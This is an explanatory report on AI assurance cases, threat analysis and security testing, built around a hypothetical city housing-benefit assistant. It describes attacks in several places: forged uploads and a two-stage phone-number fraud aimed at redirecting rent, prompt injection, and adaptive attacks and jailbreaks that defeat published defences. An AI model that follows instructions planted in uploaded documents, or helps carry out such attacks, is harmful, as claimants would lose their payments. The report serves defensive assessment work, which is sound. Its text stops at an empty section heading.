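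An objection is a reason for doubt, and the case is incomplete until the team answers it. Specialists call objections defeaters and distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, for example that testers redirected a payment. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, for example that the testers used an old version of the assistant. The claim might still be true in that case, but the city no longer has grounds to believe it.

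### Reflect, act, justify

In the HUDERAF, Leslie and colleagues divide the work into three steps. In the first, "reflect", the team sets its goals, records who helped to define them, and identifies the properties the system needs and the actions that would establish them. For the assistant, the goal might be safety, one property would be security, and one action would be to restrict what the assistant can do to payment records.

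The second step, "act", runs through design, development and deployment. The team carries out its plan, keeps a log and stores the resulting documents securely. Leslie and colleagues expect most of the evidence to come from work the team would do anyway, so the team shouldn't have to assemble everything at the end.

In the third step, "justify", the team asks who could help evaluate the evidence, whether any is missing, and whether the claims together are sufficient for the goal. Leslie and colleagues regard justification as a relationship with the people who examine the case, including regulators, buyers and those whose rights are at stake. In their example, a team claims that affected people approved a design. Its evidence is a report on a consultation in which it posted the plans to them, gave them a week to object and counted silence as approval. Even if the report is accurate, it is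 poor evidence that they approved.

Their two sample claims about security have a similar weakness. In the first, the team says it evaluated and developed its model to "minimise its vulnerability to inversion attacks". The team doesn't state how much an attacker could still recover, or what amount would be unacceptable. A note in the claim describes these attacks as reconstructing training data from the model's parameters, which an attacker would first have to obtain. A team could therefore support the claim without testing what a claimant might learn by questioning the finished assistant.

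The other sample claim, about an independent analyst's "extensive penetration testing", omits which version the analyst tested, how long the work took, whether it included the model, and what the analyst found. A test also can't keep data safe unless somebody fixes the flaws it reveals. The city would do better to claim something like: "In June, two outside testers with an ordinary claimant's login spent ten days trying to read other people's files through version 3 of the assistant, and failed." This claim is narrower, but the councillor could ask for the testers' report and compare the version number with the one in use.

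Leslie and colleagues reasonably leave the content of each case to the team, because it depends on the system. But if a team copied the samples, its document would have the right form and readers would learn very little from it.

### Why reliability and robustness depend on security

Suppose the assistant misread 20 of 1,000 documents in the city's test, an error rate of 2 per cent. That figure describes the assistant in use only if the model, the software around it and the data it consults are the same as in the test, and if the documents that claimants send are like the test documents. An attacker can break any of these conditions:

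- He replaces the model file with one that he has altered, so the city is using a model that nobody tested.
- He changes the software that decides which claims go to a caseworker, so the assistant handles doubtful claims by itself.
- He edits the table of rent ceilings, and the assistant applies the wrong figures without a single misreading.
- He leaves the system alone and forges payslips of a kind that the test didn't include.

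The effect of the forged payslips is easy to calculate. If *a* is the share of documents that come from attackers, *e* is the ordinary error rate and *s* is the share of forgeries that succeed, then:

Error rate in use = (1 − a) × e + a × s

Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents are forgeries and 90 of those succeed. The assistant also misreads 2 per cent of the other 9,900, or 198, which brings the total to 288 errors, or 2.88 per cent. A manager who watches only the average might not notice the rise, although 90 of those errors benefit criminals.

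Measurements of robustness depend on the same conditions. The city may know from tests how the assistant copes with crooked scans and coffee stains, but an attacker can look for some other distortion that fools it. If he steals a copy of the model, he can practise on it until he finds a forgery that works.

*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) examines how security affects an existing safety case, under the slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe". Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues make the same argument about smart devices in another paper, which has the slogan as its title. The slogan is more convincing as a point about safety arguments than as a literal claim about systems. If engineers show that a system is safe assuming nobody interferes with it, they have shown very little about a system that people have reason to attack. The literal claim is too strong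 because almost every system has some security weakness, and many of these systems never hurt anyone.

An example from University of York guidance on a vehicle with machine learning components shows why. The vehicle's laser sensors might detect every obstacle correctly, but someone who sent false data to the part that sets its speed could still make it crash into one. Testing the sensors' accuracy wouldn't reveal this danger.

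Attackers can also exploit safety measures. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of design and argument patterns, describes researchers who used attacks such as denial of service to force a system into its safe state. The city might have its assistant pass every confusing document to a caseworker, which is sensible when such documents are rare. But a criminal could send thousands of them, and the caseworkers might then start to skip the phone calls that protect the rent.

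### An assurance case for the rent

The city's yes to question 18 led it only to "security and robustness", so it needs a specific goal before it can build a case. The goal might be that nobody can redirect a claimant's rent by uploading documents to the assistant. The team then makes three claims.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The payment system sends rent only to the account on the claimant's record | Settings copied from the live payment system, and a log of 200 test approvals that named another account, all of which the system refused |
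| 2. The assistant can't change the account on the record | The list of permissions for the assistant's login, and a log of failed attempts to change an account through it |
| 3. A caseworker changes the account only after the claimant has confirmed the change by phone | The written procedure, and records of calls for the last 100 changes |

The team also explains why these claims are enough. To redirect the rent, an attacker must get the payment system to ignore the record or get someone to change it. An attacker who can only upload documents can work through the assistant or a caseworker, and the claims cover both. They don't cover a dishonest caseworker or a thief who has broken into the database. The goal leaves those attackers out, so the city needs other claims for them.

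Suppose a reviewer from another department reads the evidence for claim 2. She sees in the list of permissions that the assistant can update phone numbers, which it is allowed to do because claimants often upload letters with new contact details. A criminal could send a forged letter giving his own number in March, then ask for a change of account in April. The caseworker would phone the number on the record, and the criminal would confirm the change.

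This objection defeats claim 3. The call records don't show that the person who answered was the claimant, even if they are all genuine and the caseworkers followed the procedure all 100 times. The control had looked sound in the threat analysis because the city already held the number. The reviewer found the flaw by comparing the evidence for two claims probably written by different people.

To repair the case, the city removes the assistant's permission to change phone numbers. Caseworkers now call only numbers that have been on the record for six months, and a claimant without one has to show identification at the housing office. The team rewrites claim 3 to match, adds the new list of permissions, and asks a tester to try the two-stage fraud.

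The reviewer then points out that a patient criminal could have planted his number more than six months ago, so the city also has to check every number the assistant changed before the repair. A criminal might still steal a claimant's phone. The team records this remaining risk, and a senior manager decides whether the city can accept it.

### Separate reviews and the gaps between them

The city's reviewer found the flaw because all the evidence was in one place, which is rare in large organisations. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of the US Department of Defense, MITRE and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory, describes a robot that passes two reviews. The penetration testers look for familiar software flaws, and the safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group feeds the robot altered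 sensor data, which could make it move dangerously.

Kapusta and colleagues want developers to bring evidence from every review into a single case. They define assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system used within its defined scope will, throughout its life, do what its owners intend without unacceptable risk. A system counts as "assured" only when the relevant people have enough confidence in the main claim about it and have accepted the supporting case. By these definitions, a system with excellent evidence isn't assured if nobody has reviewed the case. Reviewers can also accept a weak case, so acceptance alone doesn't show that the grounds are good.

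The framework lets developers decide what evidence is needed and how reviewers will accept the case, so a lax team could set weak requirements. But the team has to write them down in the preparation phase, before the main assessments begin, which makes it harder to loosen them after a bad result. Kapusta and colleagues only outline the steps and leave templates and examples to later work, so their framework is still an unproven proposal.

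The Fraunhofer catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues can split one attack across several chapters. Its reliability chapter covers adversarial inputs, its safety and security chapter covers tampering and loss of availability, and its data protection chapter covers the disclosure of private information. If a doctored payslip misled the model into approving a false payment and revealing another claimant's address, an auditor using the catalogue would need all three chapters to follow the attack from beginning to end. She would also need separate IT security standards for flaws in the ordinary software around the model.

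This arrangement is practical because different engineers often work on the model and on the system around it. Measures under reliability mainly concern the model, and those under safety and security mainly concern the surrounding system, particularly where work on the model can't remove the risk. An auditor first works down from risks to criteria, then up from measures and test results to an argument that the system meets the criteria. Finally, she considers the chapters together and weighs any conflicts between them. If the city hired her to examine only "safety and security", she would not reach that last step.

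### Who can check the case

An assurance case is stronger if someone independent has tested its evidence. Poretschkin and colleagues say that an assessment gives more assurance when outside experts run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's results. In practice, it is hard to find such experts and give them enough access.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes both difficulties in Britain. More than 524 companies were selling AI assurance there in 2024, but independent third parties made up a fairly small part of the market. These third parties told the department that they struggled to hire people with combined knowledge of machine learning, law, governance and standards. There was no clear route into the profession, so firms trained auditors themselves. None of the existing certificates in AI assurance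 came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. A city choosing an assessor would therefore have had little except reputation to judge by.

The government decided to start by developing the assurance profession. It planned a consortium to develop a skills framework and work out what information assessors need, along with an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. It thought the market was too young to get the full benefit of accrediting firms or certifying their methods. Certifying methods too early could also suggest that experts agree on good practice when they don't. That caution seems justified, but it left buyers without an official mark of quality in the meantime.

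Access is difficult because companies worry about trade secrets, and sharing too much may also endanger their security. Security evidence is especially hard to share. As *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) points out, organisations usually share safety information widely but treat their threat analyses as sensitive. If the city published the whole case for its assistant, it would show criminals which attacks it had tried and which doubts remained. It could instead publish the goal and the claims, and show the evidence only to assessors who agree to keep it secret.

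How much access an assessor needs depends on the claim. The roadmap describes a range from reading documents to "white box" access, meaning access to the system's inner workings. To check the three claims about rent, an assessor needs the city's permissions, payment settings and call records, all of which the city controls. To check a claim that the model won't reveal its training data, she may need the supplier's cooperation. Another advantage of controls outside the model is that the city can let someone verify them without involving the supplier.

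Adler and Klaes suggest dividing the case when several organisations are involved. The supplier argues for its own component and lists its assumptions, and the buyer shows that those assumptions hold. For example, the supplier might claim that its model resists hidden instructions as long as the customer's software marks which text comes from strangers. The city would then need evidence that its software does so. This lets the supplier keep some details private, but Adler and Klaes warn that hiding too much makes it harder for others to find counterarguments.

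### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Critics object that the people who write an assurance case usually want the system to go ahead, so they look for evidence that supports their claims and stop when they have enough. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes. A neat diagram of claims may also make a weak argument look stronger than it is, and the work can turn into producing documents for their own sake.

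In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had treated the safety case largely as a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave also criticised the safety case's independent adviser for failing to do the job properly.

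Defenders of assurance cases take the problem seriously. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby devised, calls confirmation bias a "natural concern". According to the manifesto, competent outside reviewers are a good defence, but they usually look at a case only occasionally, mostly near the end. By then the city would have signed its contracts and announced a launch date.

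The method therefore requires authors to search for defeaters from the start. They can also write a countercase, a full argument that the main claim is false. For the assistant, someone would spend a few days building the best argument that a claimant can redirect rent with an uploaded document. Anyone trying to prove that would probably have found the phone numbers. Bloomfield and Fletcher's team also held two workshops where defence staff and foreign experts from outside the project looked for defeaters in the team's templates.

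According to the manifesto, a determined search for objections should also reduce paperwork. Anxious authors tend to add evidence "just in case", but if they know which doubts matter, they can leave out documents that aren't relevant to any of them. This is plausible, but it depends on the authors raising doubts that they can't easily answer. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes proposals to measure confidence by counting the objections that a team has resolved. A lazy team could score 3 out of 3 by listing only easy objections, while a thorough team that scored 18 out of 20 might well have the safer system.

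This stricter method does not appear to be widely used. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a study of 19 practitioners in which no more than two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence in a case. Experts at the workshop that Adler and Klaes describe raised the more basic problem that there are no objective criteria for accepting an assurance case, so two auditors could read the same one and disagree. Checklists are less prone to this problem and can be quicker and cheaper.

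Disagreement between auditors is less of a drawback if they have to give reasons, because the city can then investigate the point in dispute. Cost is a stronger objection, so cases should be short and written only for claims that could lead to serious harm if false. The case for the rent has three claims and fits on a page. For the pothole sorter, the city might need only one claim, that its login can't open benefit records, which an engineer could test in an afternoon.

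## Can the people who fill in an assessment recognise the threats?

The reviewer who found the flaw in the city's case for the rent knew what a criminal could do with a changed phone number. Many teams have nobody who thinks like that. A housing manager who has never heard of prompt injection may honestly report that she sees no threat from uploaded payslips. An analyst who misses an attack leaves it out of the table, so nobody chooses or tests a control for it. Researchers have studied this by asking people who build machine learning systems what they know about attacks, and by counting how many threats analysts find in a system that experts have also examined.

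### What practitioners know about attacks

The first studies were small and based on interviews. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that most practitioners lacked the tools to protect machine learning systems, or to detect and respond to attacks on them. *Adversarial* machine learning is the study of such attacks. Four of the 15 people interviewed for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) worked in cybersecurity, but they had very different ideas of what an attack would look like. One of them could not yet imagine evasion happening in real life. A participant from outside security, by contrast, explained that their product generated so little text because of hostile users.

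Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners in at least 26 countries. While 82 per cent said they knew about machine learning and 34.5 per cent about security, 28.7 per cent said they knew about attacks on machine learning. Participants read short descriptions of several attacks, each a sentence or two long, and said how relevant each was to their work. Those who said they knew about such attacks were significantly more concerned about them and had more safeguards in place. General knowledge of machine learning made less difference, and people in technical roles were no more concerned than their colleagues. If that holds for the city, adding a data scientist to the housing team will help less than adding someone who has studied attacks.

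The survey can't show that knowledge causes concern, because people who are already worried may read about attacks. Concern is also not the same as recognising a threat. Grosse and colleagues included an attack they had made up, in which a pattern hidden in the training data deletes the model after training. Participants rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some reported high concern about it.

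To find out why defences were lacking, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through a freelancing website. Hardly any had tested a model against attack before release, or even considered it, and none monitored a model for attacks afterwards. Their employers almost never required them to learn about the subject, and the available material was mostly research papers. Several thought of machine learning and security as completely separate fields. The machine learning and security teams often had little contact, and it was unclear who was responsible for defending the model. In the city, this could mean that the supplier's engineers and the IT department each leave uploaded documents to the other.

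These studies are out of date in one important respect. Grosse and colleagues published their survey before ChatGPT came out and did not include prompt injection among the attacks they described. Two papers from 2026 provide more recent evidence, though neither study is large.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, interviewed 28 Chinese developers who build AI agents on their own or in small groups, outside companies. Only one had a background in security or privacy. When asked about security, the developers mostly talked about harmful content and made-up answers, which their users complained about, and showed little awareness of attacks on the system. They relied on safeguards they had put together by hand and used no formal security tools. A city's suppliers should be better organised, but many of these developers used platforms that need little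 or no programming, and a caseworker who built an agent on one of them in her spare time would be in much the same position.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference. They report that concern about attacks is associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. This agrees with the larger survey, but a sample of 12 is too small to establish it. Researchers usually count a result as significant if its p-value, the probability of seeing a link at least that strong by chance, is below 0.05. The p-values were 0.017 and 0.035 for security, and 0.101 and 0.056 for machine learning. Ten of the 12 had worked in machine learning, so that comparison was between ten people and two, and one different answer could have changed whether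 the result counted as significant.

### When low concern is reasonable

A practitioner who dismisses the threat of an attack may be right. About half of the participants in the survey by Grosse and colleagues thought an attack on their AI in the next year was unlikely or very unlikely. Only 17.3 per cent had known anyone to get around one of their AI systems, and only five of the 139 participants described attacks on machine learning. Two of those five doubted that the attack was deliberate. Another described staff at a partner company who felt threatened by automation and sabotaged the labelling of training data, which a question about hackers would probably not have revealed.

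Participants often had a good reason for calling an attack irrelevant. For poisoning, the most common reason was that no outsider could reach the training data. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests more broadly that concern in industry may be low because companies give outsiders so little access to their models that attackers have few openings. This is a strong reason not to assume that every unworried engineer is ignorant. However, it doesn't apply to the housing-benefit assistant, since any claimant can send it a document.

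Some of the reasons were mistaken. Evasion is an attack on a model in use, but in five replies respondents dismissed it by talking about the training data, which is irrelevant. Someone reading those replies could correct the mistake. If the same people had only ticked "no" on a form, their answer would have looked the same as one from an engineer whose model attackers really could not reach.

### How many threats an analyst finds

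A threat analyst gets more help than someone answering a screening question, because threat modelling takes her through the system part by part. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured how well people use STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat. In the main part of the study, 41 master's students in computer science, in ten teams, analysed a system for publishing newspapers online. They had about 50 pages of documentation, a catalogue of possible threats and several hours of lectures on security analysis, including STRIDE. Two security experts then decided which threats applied and marked each team's report.

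On average, a team found 21.1 real threats, reported 4.9 that were wrong and missed 38.7. About 81 per cent of the threats on a typical list were therefore correct, but the list contained only 36 per cent of the threats it should have had. The average conceals large differences between teams:

| Team | Real threats found | Real threats missed | Wrong threats reported | Share of real threats found |
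|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most complete | 53 | 2 | 15 | 96% |
| The second most complete | 38 | 22 | 5 | 63% |
| The least complete | 8 | 52 | 7 | 13% |

Each of the other seven teams found less than two-fifths. Teams spent an average of 25 hours of work on the task and took about 33 minutes to identify each real threat, excluding write-up time. Teams that spent longer did not reliably produce better lists.

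In the third year, Scandariato and colleagues had another 16 students analyse a version of the system that already had some security controls. The results were slightly worse, with 76 per cent of the reported threats correct and 31 per cent of the real threats found. The students built a much larger diagram and identified only one threat every two hours.

A professional might do better than the students, because she has seen more systems and may have colleagues to consult. But the students were motivated, since the project counted for about half of their grade, and they had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who had at most two hours of it according to one of the company's managers. The experts counted a threat as missed only if it was in the catalogue the students were using, so the study doesn't show how many new kinds of attack a team would overlook.

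Even an incomplete analysis seems to be useful. The third-year teams wrote some security requirements before using STRIDE and more afterwards. At first, every team neglected authentication (checking users' identities), although their instructions included it. After the analysis, they asked for strong passwords, expiring sessions and monitoring of suspicious logins. Only four teams took part and none worked without STRIDE, so some of the improvement may have come from attempting the task a second time.

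Changing the method has helped less than one might hope. In one variant of STRIDE the analyst goes through the parts of a system, and in another the exchanges between them. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) compared the two again because an earlier comparison had been inconclusive. Teams that studied the exchanges did somewhat better, but *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) reports that the difference was not significant in either speed or correctness.

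*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) is an industrial case study comparing STRIDE with a version in which analysts consider risk at the start instead of ranking threats at the end. People who started with risk found twice as many high-priority threats and described the attacks in more detail. Those who left it until the end found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished sooner. Neither group was more productive overall. A case study can't separate the effect of the technique from that of the people who used it, but starting with risk suits a city that can afford to fix only a few problems. For the housing-benefit assistant, the team would begin with the rent and the case files, and deal with less valuable parts if it had time.

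Organisations also struggle with the work around the analysis. In a report on threat analysis in practice by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2025), organisations describe trouble with setting the scope, getting documentation, spreading the work to more teams and following up the results. Many thought it more important that developers want to do the analysis than that they are required to. This is a difficulty for any public body that makes a form compulsory, but a city can hardly make the analysis optional when the security of rent payments is at stake.

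### Help from a language model

If few people know the attacks, a language model supplied with information about them might fill the gap. Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, built such a tool for a project on self-driving forestry machines. They used Llama 2, a small model that they could run on their own computers without sending confidential documents to another company. Before answering, the tool retrieved passages from 33 documents, including a finished risk assessment from the railways and material from MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Twelve security and safety experts each tried the tool for 10 to 15 minutes, then judged a complete risk assessment it had generated.

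None of the 12 rated the document trustworthy. Nine pointed out missing information, such as a description of the system, and eight thought parts of the document were wrong. The scores for risk and damage looked arbitrary. Five found some of the content too generic, although one participant saw this as useful because specialists can overlook obvious threats. One expert called the tool dangerous if used by someone who knows nothing about cybersecurity and believes whatever it produces.

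Ten of the 12 said they would still use the tool to support their work. Nine liked the idea of having it criticise an assessment a person had already written. This seems the better use for the city too. If the model suggests a threat the team has missed, someone can check it, and if it suggests nothing, the team still has its own list.

A sample of 12 can show what experts object to and which uses they find attractive, but it is too small to give reliable percentages. Even if the researchers had picked the 12 at random, the true share of experts willing to use the tool could plausibly be anything from about half to 98 per cent. The sample was not random, since 11 of the 12 came from one company. The researchers also did not count the threats people found with and without the tool, so the study can't show whether the tool improves an assessment. All the participants were experts, whereas a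 housing team would need the help far more and would be less able to spot the tool's errors.

Llama 2 is also an old model, released in 2023, and current models would very likely write a better document. That document might also be more convincing, which would make its mistakes harder for a beginner to notice. Someone still has to decide which of the suggested threats are real for this system. According to the 2024 paper on data flow diagrams and language models, earlier experiments on threat analysis had not studied how to help people with that decision.

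### Whether the answers predict attacks

Even a well-informed answer is useful for screening only if it helps separate the systems that need more protection from the rest. The obvious test is to collect answers and compare them with what happens later. None of the surveys and experiments above did this. Grosse and colleagues came closest when they checked whether past attacks were linked to an organisation's industry, its size or how long it had used AI. They found no significant link for any of these, but they collected all their data at one time and relied on what participants remembered and were willing to report.

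A proper test would be difficult because serious attacks are rare. Suppose that 4 per cent of the systems that a form flags suffer a serious attack in a given year, compared with 2 per cent of the others. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, a researcher would need to follow about 1,100 systems in each group for a year. A city with 40 systems could use its form for decades without learning from its own incidents whether the questions work.

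The results could also mislead. If the form works, the flagged systems get extra protection and suffer fewer attacks, which may make the flags seem unnecessary. Questions about safeguards can mislead in the opposite direction. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, the number of safeguards an organisation had was related to whether it had already experienced an incident. If organisations add safeguards in response to attacks, a researcher who ignores which came first may conclude that safeguards attract attackers.

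Insurers have some of the data for a better test, since they ask customers about their security and later see their claims. Claims would still exclude attacks that nobody noticed, and an insurer's customers are not typical of public bodies. Published assessments are another possible source. Canada requires its federal departments to publish their completed algorithmic impact assessments, so researchers could have specialists examine the same systems and compare their findings with the published answers about security. Researchers would then find wrong answers without waiting for an attack.

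### Writing questions for people who miss threats

The HUDERAF depends on people knowing when to answer "unsure", because that answer stops the project until somebody settles the point. Some people do recognise the limits of their knowledge. Nine of those whom Grosse and colleagues approached read the questionnaire but declined to answer it, giving lack of knowledge as one reason. But the students in the STRIDE study rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty and did not seem to realise how much they had missed. Teams that rated threat identification as harder tended to find more threats.

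A confident "no" may therefore need more checking than an "unsure". The form could require anyone who answers "no" to name the person who considered the question and say what that person examined. If 30 of the city's 40 teams answer "no" and a security specialist spends half an hour on each answer, the checks take 15 hours, or about two working days.

Open questions make this check possible because they show how a person reached an answer, but they do not make the person better at thinking of threats. Before describing any attacks, Grosse and colleagues asked participants to name their most pressing security challenges in AI. The replies were more often about data in general or ordinary IT security than about attacks on machine learning. Poisoning came up seven times, evasion three times and model theft once, and many people wrote something as vague as "data security". A team could answer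 an open question about its housing-benefit assistant just as vaguely, and that answer would be no more useful than a ticked box.

Examples help people recognise attacks they would not have thought of. The Council of Europe's HUDERIA combines an open question with examples, which seems sensible, although neither its item B.4.1 nor ETSI's provisions name prompt injection. Examples can also mislead, since some people in the survey worried even about the made-up attack. It would help to ask how an attack could reach the system, as well as which attacks people worry about: "Who outside the organisation can put text, files or data into this system, and what could the system do as a result?" A caseworker could answer that without knowing the name of any attack, and her answer would lead a specialist to the payslips.

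The experiments also give a reason to involve a second person, even one no better than the first. If two teams working independently each find 36 per cent of the threats, together they will find about 59 per cent (1 − 0.64 × 0.64). The real gain is probably smaller, because both teams will find the easier threats. But when Scandariato and colleagues studied the two categories with the most missed threats, they saw no particular threat that teams regularly forgot, which suggests that a second team would find some of what the first had missed. An outside reviewer also doesn't need the project to go ahead. But she may know less about how the service works, so she should check the team's answers with the team instead of replacing them with her own.

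None of these studies tested the HUDERIA's security question, which is so new that there has been little time to collect completed assessments. Researchers could run a first test without them. They could give 40 public-sector teams the same description of an AI system in which specialists had identified 20 threats. Half of the teams would answer the three questions from 2021 and half would answer B.4.1, and the researchers would count how many of the threats each team named and record whether it asked for a full analysis. They could then add a third group that has a security specialist's help for an hour, to find out whether better wording or that help makes more difference.

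## Can testing show that an AI system will withstand attackers?

A team that has recognised a threat can test whether its system withstands it. Planning such a test satisfies the HUDERAF's question 20, but the team still has to work out what a pass would mean. Suppose the city's supplier runs 300 doctored payslips through the housing-benefit assistant, none of them redirects a payment, and the supplier reports that the assistant "resists prompt injection". The test shows only that those 300 files failed against one version of the assistant with one set of permissions. Whether the city can conclude more depends on who chose the files and what that person could do after the first few failed.

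The method that needs the fewest resources is to run a fixed set of attacks, often published ones, and count how many succeed. In a red-team exercise, skilled people invent attacks for the specific system and stop when their time runs out. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, observes the result of each attempt and changes method until one succeeds.

| How the tester attacks | What the city knows if every attack fails | What it still doesn't know |
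|---|---|---|
| With a fixed set of attacks | This version withstands attacks like those in the set | Whether a different kind of attack would succeed |
| In a ten-day red-team exercise | These testers, with this much access, found nothing in ten days | What better testers would find, or the same testers in a month |
| Adaptively, with full knowledge of the defence | A serious attempt to defeat this particular defence failed | Whether somebody will have a better idea |

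Even an adaptive test cannot prove that a system will withstand attackers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". When testers fail to break a defence, the strength of that evidence therefore depends largely on how hard they tried.

### What 300 failed attacks show

If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A statistician can work out how large p could be before a clean result became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5 per cent or less, the answer is roughly:

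95% upper bound on the success rate ≈ 3 / n

If 300 attacks all fail, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, because a system that failed against one attack in 100 would still withstand all 300 about 5 per cent of the time. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the supplier would need 30,000 failed attacks and no successes.

The formula works only if the tester draws the attacks independently from one fixed population. If the supplier made its 300 payslips by changing the name on a single template, its test is closer to one trial than to 300. The bound also applies only to the population sampled. Attacks that use a new method come from a different population, which the supplier has not sampled, so their success rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

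A low rate per attempt is also less comforting when the attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which grows quickly:

| Success rate per attempt | In 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. A criminal who keeps resending a failed file will probably do worse than the table suggests, and one who learns from each failure will do better. The city can reduce the number of attempts by suspending uploads from an account that sends several suspicious files, although a gang may have many accounts.

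### What happens when attackers adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of them had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers tailored their attacks to each defence, used automated search that learned from feedback, and held a competition with more than 500 participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

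Two of the defences add wording to the prompt to keep the model on its task. A standard fixed set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 per cent of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Another defence is a model that its developers trained to resist injections. The fixed attacks succeeded against it 2 per cent of the time and adaptive attacks 96 per cent. Four defences are filters that look for attacks in text. Adaptive attacks beat three of them more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth 71 per cent. On a selection of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human competitors as a group solved every test.

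The test conditions favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and, in the tests of filters, could see the filter's confidence score, which a claimant uploading a payslip could not. Nasr and colleagues wanted to learn whether anyone could break each defence, and left the question of what resources this would take to later work. They omitted the banking tasks from the collection they used to test agents because they thought those tasks were less realistic for today's agents, so they did not directly measure attacks on payments. Their results are still a strong reason to distrust a low rate that comes only from a fixed set.

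Public competitions give a broader view. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and competitors got every model to commit every type of violation they targeted. The organisers then replayed 4,700 successful attacks against 19 models. A single query caused a violation in 20 to 60 per cent of the scenarios, and with ten queries the figure approached 100 per cent for most models. Because these attacks had already worked, the replay shows how readily proven attacks transfer to other models. Its success rates would greatly overstate a beginner's chances with an attack they devised themselves.

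A later competition focused on indirect prompt injection, the kind of attack a payslip could carry. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final reply gave no sign of it. In the city, a caseworker would read a summary that looked normal. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the competitors were not running out of attacks that worked.

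The 0.5 per cent rate and the rates above 90 per cent are compatible because they have different denominators. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, including clumsy ones. Nasr and colleagues in effect measured the share of test cases in which a persistent attacker eventually succeeded.

Claude Opus 4.5 also resisted every attack in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted. That is a good result, but the model faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 320 per scenario if competitors spread them evenly. Even if the attempts had been independent and all of one kind, 320 failed attempts would give an upper bound of just under 1 per cent on the attack success rate, by the formula above.

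A real attacker might do worse than the competitors, who could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one turn at the agent, and warn against reading them as measures of security in real use. They also ran most of the models without their reasoning mode, which may affect resistance. The organisers have repeated the competition several times since, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection's report on its own model. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on finished products, which should be closer to the city's situation.

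Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) sometimes reports how long an attack takes, which is more useful to a buyer than a pass or fail. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested was still open to some form of bypass. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's red team had got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. Needing six hours of an expert's time is a real obstacle for a casual attacker, but it is a small expense for a gang that hopes to steal rent from thousands of people.

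Attackers' tools are improving too. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, published in November 2026, describes tests in which AI models attacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and links a model's skill at these attacks to its skill at other kinds of hacking. If a supplier tested the assistant in March with one attacking model, the result may be a poor guide to what a stronger model could do in September.

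### NIST's proof about guardrails

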